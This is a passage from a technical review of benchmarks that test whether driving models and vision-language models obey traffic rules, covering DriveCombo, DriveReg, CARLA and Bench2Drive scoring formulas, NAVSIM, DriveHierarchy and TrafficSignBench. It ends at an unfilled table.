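All 14 models improved at every level when given text instead of images, but only by 2 to 7 points. GPT-5 pro's score rose from 86.9% to 89.2% on single rules and from 44.2% to 47.4% on conflicts. The gap between the two shrank only from 42.7 points to 41.8, so poor vision explains about one point of it.

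This looks very different from DriveQA, where GPT-4o did about 40 points worse on images of junctions than on text questions about right of way. The models in DriveCombo are newer, which may explain some of the difference. DriveQA's junction questions also depend on exactly where each car is. DriveCombo's answer options describe specific driving actions, and a model might guess much of the situation from them.

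It isn't clear how many of the questions a model could answer from the options alone, because the written descriptions supply the same information as the images. A text-only control would help to settle this, but Ma and colleagues don't report one.

### Prompting, retrieved rules and fine-tuning

Ma and colleagues tried three ways to improve five of the smaller open models. They first told the models to reason step by step. They then added five passages retrieved from the official rule books, and finally they fine-tuned the models on DriveCombo questions. Each method came on top of the previous ones. Qwen3-VL 8B had the best final score on conflicts:

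| Qwen3-VL 8B | Conflicts | Average of all levels |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 35.0% | 58.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 36.8% | 60.2% |
| Plus retrieved rules | 40.9% | 62.8% |
| Plus fine-tuning | 60.2% | 80.6% |

The score of 60.2% on conflicts came from combining step-by-step reasoning, retrieved rules and fine-tuning, although Ma and colleagues present it as the score of the best fine-tuned model. Across the five models, step-by-step reasoning alone raised the average by only 1 to 3 points. Adding retrieved rules brought the total gain to between 4 and 7 points, and adding fine-tuning brought it to between 22 and 30.

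Retrieved rules probably helped little with conflicts because the model still has to know which rule takes priority. The retrieved passages may contain both rules, but the test prompt doesn't give the order of priority used to decide the correct answer. A fine-tuned model can learn this order from thousands of labeled examples, and it can also learn what kind of option tends to be correct. Adding the order to the prompt for models that weren't fine-tuned would be an easy way to test how much of their failure comes from not knowing it.

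Fine-tuning on DriveCombo also reduced trajectory error on the nuScenes recordings. Ma and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.6's average error fell from 3.24 to 2.68 metres, or 17.3%. But the errors they list for one, two and three seconds ahead average 2.83 metres, which would be a drop of about 13%. Training the same model on DriveQA gave an average of 2.91 metres, so DriveCombo's advantage over simpler rule questions is small.

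### Who decided the right answers

According to Ma and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote each scenario in DriveCombo, along with its four answer options, the correct answer and an explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checked each question, and it entered the benchmark only if all three approved it. People screened the incorrect answer options, and human experts checked a random 5% of the accepted questions.

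The three models that checked the questions were also among the 14 tested, and they had the three highest scores on conflicts. Any advantage they got from checking can't have been large, because each chose a different answer from the approved one on more than half of the conflict questions, even with the scene described in words. Apparently the models accepted an answer when it came with an explanation, but often didn't arrive at it themselves. That could mean the questions are hard, or that the models approved answers they shouldn't have.

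The human score of over 98% is the best evidence that the answers are sound, but it is surprisingly high given how the questions were written. In their published instructions, Ma and colleagues told Claude to make correct answers "counterintuitive but reasonable" and to avoid always making the safest option the right one. A model that strongly prefers caution would then be wrong more often than one that guesses, which may partly explain the scores below 25%.

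The instructions for conflict questions also called for scenes that don't fully meet the conditions of any single rule, so that the test-taker has to judge whether a rule applies at all. For example, the description should not state that visibility is poor, but should let the test-taker infer this from how the sensors behave. The test-taker therefore has to deal with vague conditions as well as conflicting rules, and the vagueness may partly explain why GPT-5 pro's score fell from 69.8% on mixed pairs to 44.2% on conflicts. Testing it on conflict questions with clear-cut conditions would show how much of the fall is due to vagueness.

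The instructions also contain a mistake. In a sample question about an approaching ambulance, option A is to pull over and stop, and option B is to keep going at the same speed. The sample marks B as correct, but its explanation supports A. The later checks should have caught most such errors in the benchmark itself, but human experts saw only one question in twenty.

Ma and colleagues base their order of priority on two Chinese legal texts and give no separate order for the other four countries. The top of the list is probably uncontroversial almost everywhere, but lower down, it is less clear that British or American law would always rank a road marking above another driver's right of way.

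The images are simulated, and CARLA's stock of vehicles and objects limits what they can show. Four frames also can't reproduce the sound of a siren, which is often how drivers first notice an ambulance. There appear to be no published DriveCombo scores for models released in 2026, so the results above may well understate what the best current models can do.

Ma and colleagues have also begun to use the scenes for closed-loop tests. They ran UniAD and VAD, a similar driving network without language, on 15 short routes, and each completed 2. UniAD's driving score was 27.6, compared with 45.8 on Bench2Drive, an existing set of CARLA routes. The scenes are evidently difficult to drive, but the scores don't show whether the conflicting rules were the reason.

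### The same question in another country

Scores on DriveCombo also vary by country. On single rules, the six proprietary models averaged 86.3% for the United States, 85.9% for China, 83.6% for the United Kingdom, 79.1% for Australia and 73.9% for Japan. The models may have scored lower on Australian and Japanese rules because they saw less text about them during training. Driving on the left can't be the main reason, because the British results are close to the American ones.

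Every DriveCombo question names the country, so a model doesn't need to work out where it is. This simplification is reasonable because a real car can determine its position. Applying the right local law is harder, and one solution is to look the law up.

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Driving with Regulation*, built a system called DriveReg that does this for Boston, Los Angeles and Singapore. It works in four steps:

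1. A VLM describes the scene from the car's camera images and writes a search query. The description covers the road layout, signs, lane markings and other road users that matter for the planned manoeuvre.
2. A search program finds the most similar paragraphs in the local regulations, splits them into sentences and keeps the most relevant ones.
3. A language model, GPT-4o from 2024, separates binding rules from safety advice.
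4. For each possible action, such as turning right while slowing down, GPT-4o gives one label for legality and another for safety. Only actions that pass on both remain.

An action's legality and safety labels can differ. In one Boston scene, the car approaches an empty pedestrian crossing. DriveReg labels accelerating as legal but unsafe, because drivers should be careful near crossings even when nobody is on them.

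The regulations that Cai and colleagues collected for Boston include the city's traffic rules, Massachusetts laws, the state driver's manual, 12 court cases and 10 widely accepted driving norms.

They tested the system on 500 scenarios. Of these, 360 are written descriptions, with 100 normal and 20 hard cases for each city. Hard cases involve unusual local rules or at least three rules at once, such as a school bus at a junction with broken signals. The other 140 are real scenes with a front-camera image, taken from nuScenes and the researchers' own drives in Los Angeles. The table shows how often GPT-4o correctly judged whether an action was legal, with and without help.

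| Written scenarios | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with retrieved rules | Full DriveReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Hard | 86% | 95% | 99% |

Retrieved rules helped far more here than with DriveCombo's conflicts. In the hard cases, the error rate fell from 14% to 5%, probably because the models had lacked a specific local fact, such as Boston's requirement to stay in the right lane unless overtaking or preparing to turn left. The question becomes fairly easy once the model has the text of that rule.

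These percentages aren't comparable with DriveCombo's. DriveReg's answers are yes or no, so guessing would score about 50%, and always choosing the more common label could score higher. Cai and colleagues also designed the written scenarios to cover the categories in the same regulations that the program searches. There was nearly always a relevant rule to find. In a check on the 20 hard Boston cases, the program found every relevant rule each time, while ordinary keyword search did so in 60% of them.

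Results on real scenes were slightly lower. DriveReg judged legality correctly for 94% of actions in Boston, 95% in Los Angeles and 91% in Singapore, compared with 86%, 91% and 84% for GPT-4o alone. In all three cities, GPT-4o alone was better at judging safety than legality. Some of DriveReg's remaining errors were visual, such as mistaking a solid lane marking for a broken one, and retrieving the right rule doesn't prevent them.

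In one of the real scenes from Singapore, the car turns right at a red light, which DriveReg correctly labels illegal. The scene is a slightly misleading example of a difference in law, because Singapore drives on the left. A right turn there crosses the oncoming lanes, while in the United States it follows the kerb. A model that applied the American rule allowing right turns on red literally in Singapore would permit a much more dangerous manoeuvre.

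Cai and colleagues also ran DriveReg in a car in Los Angeles while a human drove. It took about two seconds per decision with full reasoning and about one second when it gave only the labels. At the wet junction, the car travels 16 metres in two seconds, which is the distance to the stop line. The researchers consider DriveReg's speed suitable for high-level decisions, but a faster system would have to do the braking.

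### Finding the law that applies

DriveReg searches for rules whose wording resembles the scene. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* that this often retrieves the wrong rules. For example, a search about roadworks may return general speed limits instead of the special rules for work zones.

Their alternative is to describe laws and scenes with the same set of 227 tags, which cover things like the type of road, signs, weather and other road users. They divided four Chinese traffic laws and one national standard into 310 provisions, and labelled each with the tags that must be present for it to apply. If $K$ is the set of tags for a provision and $Q$ the set for a scene, the provision applies when

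$$K \subseteq Q$$

Suppose a provision limits speed on urban roads in fog, so that $K$ contains "urban road" and "fog". A scene tagged "urban road", "fog" and "night" includes both, so the provision applies. If a model wrongly added "junction" to $K$, the limit would apply only at junctions. If it left out "fog", the limit would apply on every urban road in any weather.

Jian and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-8B, a text-only language model from 2025, could assign the tags itself. Recall is the share of the correct tags that the model found, precision is the share of the model's tags that were correct, and F1 combines the two.

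| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 0.956 | 0.193 | 0.304 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.390 | 0.873 | 0.441 |
| With retrieved definitions | 0.925 | 0.397 | 0.513 |
| Jian and colleagues' method | 0.953 | 0.763 | 0.804 |

On its own, the model added far too many tags. For example, if a provision mentioned traffic lights, it often added "intersection", because the two usually occur together. After fine-tuning, it added so few tags that it missed most of the correct ones. Jian and colleagues instead left the model unchanged and trained a short numerical prompt for each tag, which the model receives together with the text of the law. They report a 29.1% improvement over the next-best method, but this is the difference in percentage points between the two F1 scores. The relative improvement is about 57%.

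They then used the matched provisions to list what a car must and must not do in a given scene. The test scenes came from 5,897 recorded Chinese traffic scenarios, which contain 896 different combinations of tags. They scored the lists by word overlap with reference lists. The method scored 0.733 for obligations and 0.772 for prohibitions, compared with 0.364 and 0.390 for the best alternatives. Word overlap is a weak measure of legal meaning, but a score about twice as high probably reflects a real improvement.

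Qwen3-8B alone scored only 0.234 and 0.152 on this task, even though it did well on questions from the Chinese driving-licence exam. It could recall lawful behaviour when a question described the situation in textbook terms, but it couldn't reliably work out which rules applied to a recorded scene. Its task was also easier than a car's would be, because it received the correct tags and didn't have to identify anything in an image.

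Jian and colleagues also used their method to monitor real cars. At a national competition in China, 20 self-driving systems from research institutions drove on real roads among simulated traffic. A program in each car compared the car's movements with the rules for the scene and flagged violations, which experts then confirmed. Seventeen of the 20 systems illegally crossed or straddled lane markings. More than half failed to give way when required, for example to emergency vehicles or pedestrians at a marked crossing. The organisers had designed the 15 test scenarios to provoke violations, so these rates are probably much higher than they would be in ordinary traffic.

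## How simulated driving scores count traffic violations

Monitoring cars on real roads, as Jian and colleagues did, requires a test site and experts to confirm each violation. Most researchers instead test driving systems in a simulator, and many calculate the driving score with a formula from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of systems that drive in the CARLA simulator.

### The CARLA formula

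For each route, the Leaderboard gives the system a list of points to pass and directions such as "turn left at the junction". The system has to reach the destination using its own sensors. Its driving score on route $i$ is

$$\text{driving score}_i = R_i \times P_i$$

where $R_i$ is the percentage of the route it completed and $P_i$ is a penalty factor that starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. The overall score is the average over all routes.

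CARLA has changed how it calculates $P_i$. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* gives a product,

$$P_i = \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$ and $p_j$ is the multiplier for that type. Version 2.1 replaced it in March 2025. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives

$$P_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

with a new coefficient $c_j$ for each type. The last two columns of the table show the score of a car that finishes its route with one infraction.

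| Infraction | $p_j$ in 2.0 | $c_j$ in 2.1 | Score in 2.0 | Score in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50 | 50 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 60 | 58.8 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 65 | 62.5 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 70 | 71.4 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 70 | 71.4 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 80 | 80 |
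| Taking over 4 minutes to get past a scenario | 0.70 | 0.40 | 70 | 71.4 |
| Driving too slowly for a quarter of the route | 0.70 at worst | 0.40 at worst | 70 | 71.4 |

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* has the same multipliers as version 2.0 for collisions, red lights and stop signs, but none for emergency vehicles, timeouts or slow driving. In all three versions, distance driven off the road earns no credit, and the route ends early if the car strays more than 30 metres from it or stays blocked for 180 simulated seconds.

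The list of penalties leaves out much of traffic law. It includes a penalty for driving too slowly but none for speeding. A car that fails to give way to an ordinary vehicle receives no penalty unless the two collide.

The sample results file in CARLA's documentation shows a penalty factor of 0.8 for a car that ran one red light, which doesn't match any of the three versions. Evaluators should therefore recalculate the score from the list of infractions.

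### A red light against an unfinished route

Suppose that one car runs a red light and finishes its route, while another obeys every rule but gets stuck after 65% of the route. In version 2.0, their scores are

$$100 \times 0.70 = 70 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 65 \times 1 = 65$$

In version 2.1, the first car scores $100 / 1.4 = 71.4$ and the second still scores 65, so the car that broke the law ranks higher in both versions. To beat it, the lawful car would have to complete more than 70% of the route in version 2.0, or more than 71.4% in version 2.1.

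A car that obeys traffic rules can also lose points for driving slowly. If it finishes the route but gets the full speed penalty in all four quarters of the route, it scores 24 in version 2.0 and 38.5 in version 2.1. A car that finishes at normal speed but runs four red lights gets the same scores.

Running the stop sign at the wet junction would lower the score by a fifth in either version, if the car made no other mistakes.

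### Why CARLA changed the formula

Under the old formula, a car could often score higher by giving up. Take a 10-kilometre route and a car that runs a red light at the end of every kilometre. If the car stops for good after one of these violations, it gets the following score:

| Distance driven | Red lights run | Score in 2.0 | Score in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 1 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| 3 km | 3 | 10.3 | 13.6 |
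| 5 km | 5 | 8.4 | 16.7 |
| 10 km | 10 | 2.8 | 20.0 |

In version 2.0, the car scores highest if it stops after 3 kilometres. Driving further adds to the score, but running the next red light cuts the total by 30%. In version 2.1, the score keeps rising until the end of the route.

The CARLA team explained that participants had worked this out and were looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their systems. The team expects the new formula to make early stopping pointless. It does for a car that breaks rules at a steady rate, as in the table, but a car that has broken no rules can still score higher by stopping early. For example, if it has completed 80% of a route and would run one red light in the rest, it scores 80 by stopping and 71.4 by finishing.

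CARLA also advises against comparing scores from versions 2.0 and 2.1. For the same drive, the car in the table would score 2.8 under one version and 20 under the other.

### Bench2Drive and its two main scores

The official Leaderboard routes are several kilometres long, and most systems have scored so low on them that their results were hard to tell apart. The 2024 benchmark Bench2Drive uses 220 short routes instead. *BLUE* (2026), which presents a vision-language-action model, describes these routes as covering 44 types of scenario, 23 weather conditions and 12 towns. A Bench2Drive score therefore averages results across very different weather.

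Bench2Drive builds on Leaderboard 2.0 and detects the same kinds of infraction, including collisions and running red lights or stop signs, but it treats slow driving differently. According to *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), Bench2Drive compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic at 20 points along the route and reports the result as a separate efficiency score.

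Some researchers still include the speed penalty in the driving score, which makes a considerable difference. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives two scores for Hydra-NeXt, a driving network from 2025: 65.9 with the speed penalty, and 73.9 under Bench2Drive's own rules, which omit the penalty and allow more time.

Besides the driving score, Bench2Drive reports a success rate, which is the share of routes that the car finishes in time without any violation. The two can differ widely. A car that finishes ten routes but runs one red light on each has a driving score of 70 and a success rate of 0%. A car that drives seven routes perfectly and never moves on the other three also has a driving score of 70, but its success rate is 70%.

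The success rate is a stricter test of whether a model obeys traffic law, because driving farther can't make up for a violation. But it counts a missed stop sign, a collision with a pedestrian and a late arrival as equally bad.

Route length also matters. According to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), each route is only about 150 metres long and contains exactly one safety-critical situation. Driving that distance at 8 metres per second takes about 19 seconds.

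A car that runs one red light per kilometre would run one on about 15% of Bench2Drive's short routes and get a driving score of 95.5. On the 10-kilometre route, the same formula would give it 2.8. A car can therefore score highly on Bench2Drive while breaking traffic rules at a rate no licensing authority would accept. The paper also warns that models see the test towns during training, so the score is weak evidence of how well they drive in unfamiliar places.

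### Results for VLAs

Other systems are usually compared with SimLingo, a camera-only VLA from 2025. Hu and colleagues report a driving score of 85.94 for SimLingo. *Bench2Drive*, an undated online ranking, lists that score under the name SimLingo-Base, while Wang and colleagues give SimLingo a driving score of 86.02 and a success rate of 67.27%. The table compares SimLingo with other systems, using figures from these sources.

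| System | Kind | Year | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 | Driving network | 2026 | 89.2 | 70.0% |
| DiffRefiner | Driving network | 2025 | 87.1 | 71.4% |
| TransFuser++ with VLAAD-MIL | Driving network with vision-language collision training | 2026 | 87.0 | 72.0% |
| HiP-AD | Driving network | 2025 | 86.8 | 69.1% |
| SimLingo | VLA | 2025 | 86.0 | 67.3% |
| ORION | VLA | 2025 | 77.7 | – |
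| DriveMoE | VLA | 2025 | 74.2 | – |
| UniAD | Driving network | 2023 | 45.8 | 16.4% |

In the table, networks without a language model do as well as SimLingo or slightly better, which gives little support to Hu and colleagues' view that SimLingo's result is evidence that language helps a model to drive. The differences between the top scores are also too small to mean much, because Wang and colleagues estimate that scores vary by about 5 points between runs of the same model, and most published scores come from a single run. SparseDriveV2 has the highest driving score in the table but only the third-highest success rate.

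SimLingo's success rate corresponds to 148 of the 220 routes, so it failed on 72. If the successful routes scored 100 each, the failed ones averaged about 57. A car that finishes a route but runs one red light scores 70, so at least some of the failed routes must have involved something worse, such as a collision, several violations or an unfinished route.

A count of the red lights and stop signs SimLingo ran would be more useful, but there appears to be no published breakdown of its Bench2Drive failures by type of violation. The closest substitute is Bench2Drive's five skill scores, for merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and traffic signs. Each is the success rate on the routes that call for that skill. The traffic-sign score isn't a measure of obedience to signs, because a car that stops correctly at a sign and then hits a cyclist still fails the route.

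Some researchers have started to report one kind of failure separately. *AlignDrive* (2026), which presents a driving network that scored 89.07 in the online ranking, also reports the share of scenarios in which the car hit a moving vehicle. Red-light and stop-sign violations are still combined with the other failures.

### What NAVSIM's scores include

NAVSIM, another benchmark from 2024, uses recordings of real driving. A model plans a path for the next four seconds, and a program checks it against what the other road users did in the recording. The test is open-loop because those road users don't react to the model's car, but NAVSIM's score resembles those of closed-loop tests.

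Papers disagree about how well NAVSIM covers traffic rules, partly because it has two scores. Wang and colleagues give the original as

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}$$

$NC$ measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and $DAC$ measures whether it stays in the drivable area. $TTC$ measures whether the car keeps a safe time gap before a possible collision, $C$ measures comfort, and $EP$ measures progress along the route. If $NC$ or $DAC$ is zero, the whole score is zero.

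The extended score, EPDMS, adds two more factors of this kind, one for driving in the correct direction and one for obeying traffic lights. It also adds lane keeping and another comfort measure to the weighted average.

Suppose a model plans a smooth path through a red light with no other traffic nearby. The original score could be 100 because none of its five terms covers traffic lights, while the extended score would be 0. Neither score has a term for stop signs or speed limits, so a path that runs the stop sign at the wet junction could get 100 on both.

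Under the extended score, a model receives no penalty for breaking a rule if the human driver in the recording broke the same rule. This is sensible where the map is wrong or a police officer waved the driver through, but it also excuses a model for copying a human's real violation.

Wang and colleagues compared NAVSIM's original score with the Bench2Drive driving score for eight driving networks, none of them VLAs. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.90, where 1 means they put the networks in the same order and about 0 means the orders are unrelated. Trajectory error was a much worse predictor of the driving score. Across seven networks, the correlation was −0.36, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero with so few networks. UniAD had the smallest error of the seven, 0.73 metres, but the second-lowest driving score.

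Of NAVSIM's individual terms, progress correlated most strongly with the driving score, at 0.83, compared with 0.45 for avoiding collisions. All eight networks scored at least 97.8% on avoiding collisions, so they differed little on that term.

SafeDrive, the most cautious of the eight, ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop partly to penalties for slow driving. But they used the version of Bench2Drive that leaves those penalties out of the driving score, so the drop must have another cause, possibly timeouts.

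A correlation of 0.90 is high, but it is between a score that leaves out traffic lights and one in which they are a small part. It therefore doesn't show that NAVSIM scores can be used to tell which system obeys traffic laws better.

### From answering questions to driving

*DriveHierarchy* (2026), released in September, tests the same models on questions and on driving. It has four levels:

| Level | What the model has to do |
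|---|---|
| 1. Perception | Count, locate and describe things in one image, and estimate distances |
| 2. Memory | Combine several cameras or moments, for example to count each car only once |
| 3. Reasoning | Predict what another road user will do, and put images in order of time |
| 4. Driving | Steer and choose a speed in CARLA |

The first three levels use 14,000 questions based on existing datasets, including DriveLM and nuScenes. None of their 14 task types tests knowledge of what a traffic rule requires. The fourth level has 100 scenarios of ten kinds, such as pedestrians crossing, sudden braking ahead and roundabouts.

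The test covered 15 open VLMs, mostly from 2025, including 13 general models and two specialised for driving. Four times a second, each model receives a front camera image, a view from above showing the route, the car's speed and the next points on the route. It replies with a steering value and a target speed, which a program converts into steering, throttle and brake commands. If the program can't read a reply, the car keeps its previous command.

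The driving score is the product of route completion, safety and efficiency:

$$S = S_{\text{route}} \times S_{\text{safety}} \times S_{\text{eff}}$$

The safety factor falls to 0.2 after a collision with a vehicle, 0.3 after one with a fixed object and 0 after one with a pedestrian. Time spent off the road reduces it further. The model's instructions include obeying traffic lights, stop signs and right of way, but the published list of penalties doesn't cover violations of these rules, so under that list a car could run every red light and still score 100.

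In practice, no model came near 100. The table shows the average scores of seven of the 15:

| Model | Questions | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.5 | 12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 54.5 | 9.4 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 45.5 | 5.4 |
| ReasonDrive 7B (driving-specific) | 43.1 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 49.6 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 45.1 | 0.9 |
| DA-DriveLM 4B (driving-specific) | 38.3 | 0.02 |

The best score, 12.6, is what a car would get if it hit another vehicle 63% of the way along every route. Gemma did best when a car ahead braked suddenly, scoring 43.9. In the turning scenarios, every model scored below 1. The models were failing at basic control of the car, so their scores give almost no evidence about whether they would obey the law. The scores also can't be compared with SimLingo's 86, because SimLingo was trained to drive and was scored differently.

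Models that answered questions better tended to drive better. The rank correlation with driving was 0.66 for perception, 0.60 for memory and 0.42 for reasoning. With only 15 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.52 to pass the usual significance test, so the link with reasoning may be due to chance.

A model's driving score was often higher or lower than its score on questions would suggest. Qwen3-VL 32B and Gemma 3 27B had almost the same score on questions, but Gemma's driving score was more than three times as high. ReasonDrive had the fourth-lowest score on questions and the fourth-highest for driving. The researchers ran each model only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

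They also fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 8B on the questions where it was furthest behind the best model. Its driving score rose from 0.9 to 8.0, although it had no training on the driving scenarios. This suggests that learning to answer the questions can improve driving. But training on perception, memory or reasoning alone gave similar scores, between 4.6 and 5.2. If the particular skill mattered, the scores would probably differ more. The model may have learned something more general, such as how to read road images or give usable numbers.

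After this training, the model scored about 66 on the questions, well above all 15 original models, but it still drove worse than Gemma or Qwen2.5-VL 72B. Good answers are therefore weak evidence of good driving, and even weaker evidence of lawful driving, which neither half of DriveHierarchy measures.

### One score or separate counts

The main argument for a composite score is that it penalises standing still. A car that never left its starting point would have a perfect record if evaluators only counted violations, but it scores 0 with the CARLA formula. A single number also makes it easy to rank systems and see whether a new version has improved.

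Combining violations into one score requires someone to decide how much each violation counts. In version 2.0, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.50 and running two red lights multiplies it by 0.49, so the collision counts as very slightly less serious. In version 2.1, a pedestrian collision counts as much as two and a half red lights. Few people would defend either weighting as a principle of traffic law, and neither is much use to an engineer who wants to know what to fix.

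Wang and colleagues recommend publishing the components of a score along with the total. The case for this seems strong in tests of traffic law, because CARLA's results file already lists every violation with its type and location, and gives the number of each type per kilometre. Researchers could publish these figures next to the driving score without running new tests. They should also include route completion, because a car that barely moves can appear to obey the law.

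Violations per kilometre can mislead because they depend on how many signs and lights the car met. Running two red lights in 10 kilometres is much worse if the car came to four red lights than if it came to 40. A fair comparison must account for how many times the car had to obey the rule. Evaluators can control that number by building the test around a single rule, which also lets them check whether systems with high driving scores are the ones that obey signs.

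## Simulator tests built around one traffic rule

To test whether a car obeys one traffic rule, an evaluator designs a scene in which a driver would be tempted to break it and writes a rule checker, a program that determines from the car's recorded motion whether the car broke the rule. The result is usually a compliance rate, the share of test episodes in which the car didn't break the rule.

### From a rule to a program

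Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, argue that traffic rules are too vague for a program to monitor unless they are restated in a formal language. They formalized the rules for dual carriageways in temporal logic, which can express that a condition must always hold, or must hold until something else happens. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) divides each rule into spatial and temporal parts and uses clocks to represent the timing.

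For the stop sign at the wet junction, the spatial part is a zone just before the line. The temporal part is that the car has to stand still in that zone before it crosses. If $d(t)$ is the distance from the front bumper to the line and $v(t)$ is the car's speed, a car that crosses at time $T$ has obeyed the sign if, at some time $t < T$,

$$0 \le d(t) \le 5 \text{ m} \quad \text{and} \quad v(t) < 0.1 \text{ m/s}$$

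The evaluator has to choose both numbers. The 5-metre zone here comes from the stop-sign test in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026). The rolling stop described earlier has an average error of only half a metre, but it fails this check because the car is still moving at about 2 metres per second when it crosses the line. However, a car that stands still can score well if the compliance rate is the only measure, just as it can if violations are simply counted.

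### Scenes that make a violation tempting

Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026), in *TrafficSignBench*, wrote checkers for 34 traffic signs and built scenes for them in MetaDrive, an open-source driving simulator. They point out that placing a car at random rarely tests whether it obeys a rule, because the speed limit may match the speed at which the car would drive anyway, or there may be nobody to give way to.

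The clearest design is for signs that close a road or forbid a turn. Two routes lead to the destination and the sign forbids the shorter one, so a planner that looks only for the shortest route will break the rule. For give-way signs, the simulator holds a line of cars on the main road and releases it just as the tested car approaches. At pedestrian crossings, some people arrive late or in successive groups, so a car that sets off too early meets the later arrivals.

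The signs come from the Russian traffic code, which follows an international convention. Smirnova and colleagues left out warning signs, signs that apply only at certain times or to certain vehicles, and signs not found in Moscow's sign database. They estimate that between 84% and 100% of the 34 signs have an equivalent in each of six other countries, including 97% in the United Kingdom and 91% in China. Some signs merely end a restriction or duplicate another sign's legal effect, so the 34 signs produce 29 types of scenario:

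| Group | Scenario types | What the car has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | 6 | Give way at junctions, roundabouts and crossings |
| Speed | 4 | Keep to maximum and minimum speeds |
| Obstacles | 8 | Go around blocked roads and stay out of reserved lanes |
| Routing | 11 | Avoid forbidden roads and turns |

The road layouts are pieces of real Moscow maps. Each scenario type has 100 maps, 80 for training and 20 for testing, and each map appears in 10 versions that differ in traffic, starting speeds and other conditions. This gives 29,000 scenes, of which 5,800 are for testing. No map is in both sets, so a planner can't pass by memorizing a junction.

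### Obeying the sign and arriving

The main measure counts an episode as a success only if the car obeys the sign and also reaches its destination. For $N$ episodes of one scenario type, the joint score is

$$J = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} c_k \, a_k$$

where $c_k$ is 1 if the checker records no violation in episode $k$, and $a_k$ is 1 if the car arrives. Suppose that a car obeys the sign in nine episodes out of ten and arrives in seven, but one of those seven arrivals involved the violation. Its joint score is 60%. The overall score is the average over the 29 types, so every type has equal weight.

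Smirnova and colleagues tested 17 planners. Eight are standard: five versions of IDM, a formula that sets the car's speed from the gap to the vehicle ahead, and three trained planners, PPO, CaRL and PlanT-2. Another eight are the same planners with the rules built in as hard constraints, such as braking before a stop line. The last is a fine-tuned version of PlanT-2. The table gives joint scores in percent for some of the planners, with driving scores for comparison.

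| Planner | Priority | Speed | Obstacles | Routing | All types | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 14.6 | 26.6 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 35.7 |
| IDM, second variant | 17.9 | 33.6 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 28.0 |
| PPO | 3.0 | 17.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 35.6 |
| CaRL | 2.0 | 10.2 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 39.6 |
| PlanT-2 | 5.8 | 29.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 5.9 | 28.6 |
| PlanT-2, fine-tuned | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.8 | 58.4 | 72.3 | 74.2 |
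| CaRL with built-in rules | 80.6 | 95.2 | 87.9 | 68.5 | 80.0 | 80.9 |

The standard planners scored between 2.9% and 9.0%, but they were not designed to use the signs in this test. No planner in the test receives camera images, and none is a VLM. The simulator supplies sign identities as data to the planners that can use them, so the scores measure planning, not whether a model can see a sign.

PlanT-2, described in *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025), receives a list of nearby objects, a simple road map and the speed limit. The list includes stop signs and traffic lights but has no category for "no entry" or "no left turn" signs, so when one of these signs closes the shorter of two routes, the planner cannot detect it. In the training scenes for these signs, the route supplied to the planner even leads down the forbidden road. If the test scenes work the same way, the planner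 is almost certain to score near zero on routing.

The same planner had a driving score of 92.4 on Bench2Drive, higher than any system in the earlier table. Missing sign data explains only part of the contrast between that score and the 5.9% here. PlanT-2 also had to drive in a different simulator from CARLA, where it had learned to drive by imitating PDM-Lite. It collided in 43.3% of episodes and reached its destination in only 56.1%, so it was driving poorly even apart from the signs.

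### What fine-tuning taught PlanT-2

To produce training examples, Smirnova and colleagues ran all eight planners with built-in rules on the 23,200 training scenes. For each scene, they kept at most two drives that obeyed the sign and reached the destination, chosen for speed and comfort. They also gave PlanT-2 an input for sign identities and a memory for the sign currently in force, because a speed limit still applies after the car has passed the sign. These additions made the model only 0.4% larger.

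Fine-tuning raised PlanT-2's joint score from 5.9% to 72.3%, above the 67.3% that the original PlanT-2 scored with hard constraints. But a planner can get a better score without learning what signs mean. Gerstenecker and colleagues had already found such shortcuts in PlanT-2, which had learned to react to traffic cones regardless of where the obstacle was. When they moved a construction site to the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if its own lane were blocked. When they removed the cones but left the warning sign, it drove straight at the obstacle.

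Smirnova and colleagues therefore repeated 580 test scenes, leaving the signs in place as physical objects but giving the planner no information about their type.

| Group | Joint score with signs | Joint score without | Compliance with signs | Compliance without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
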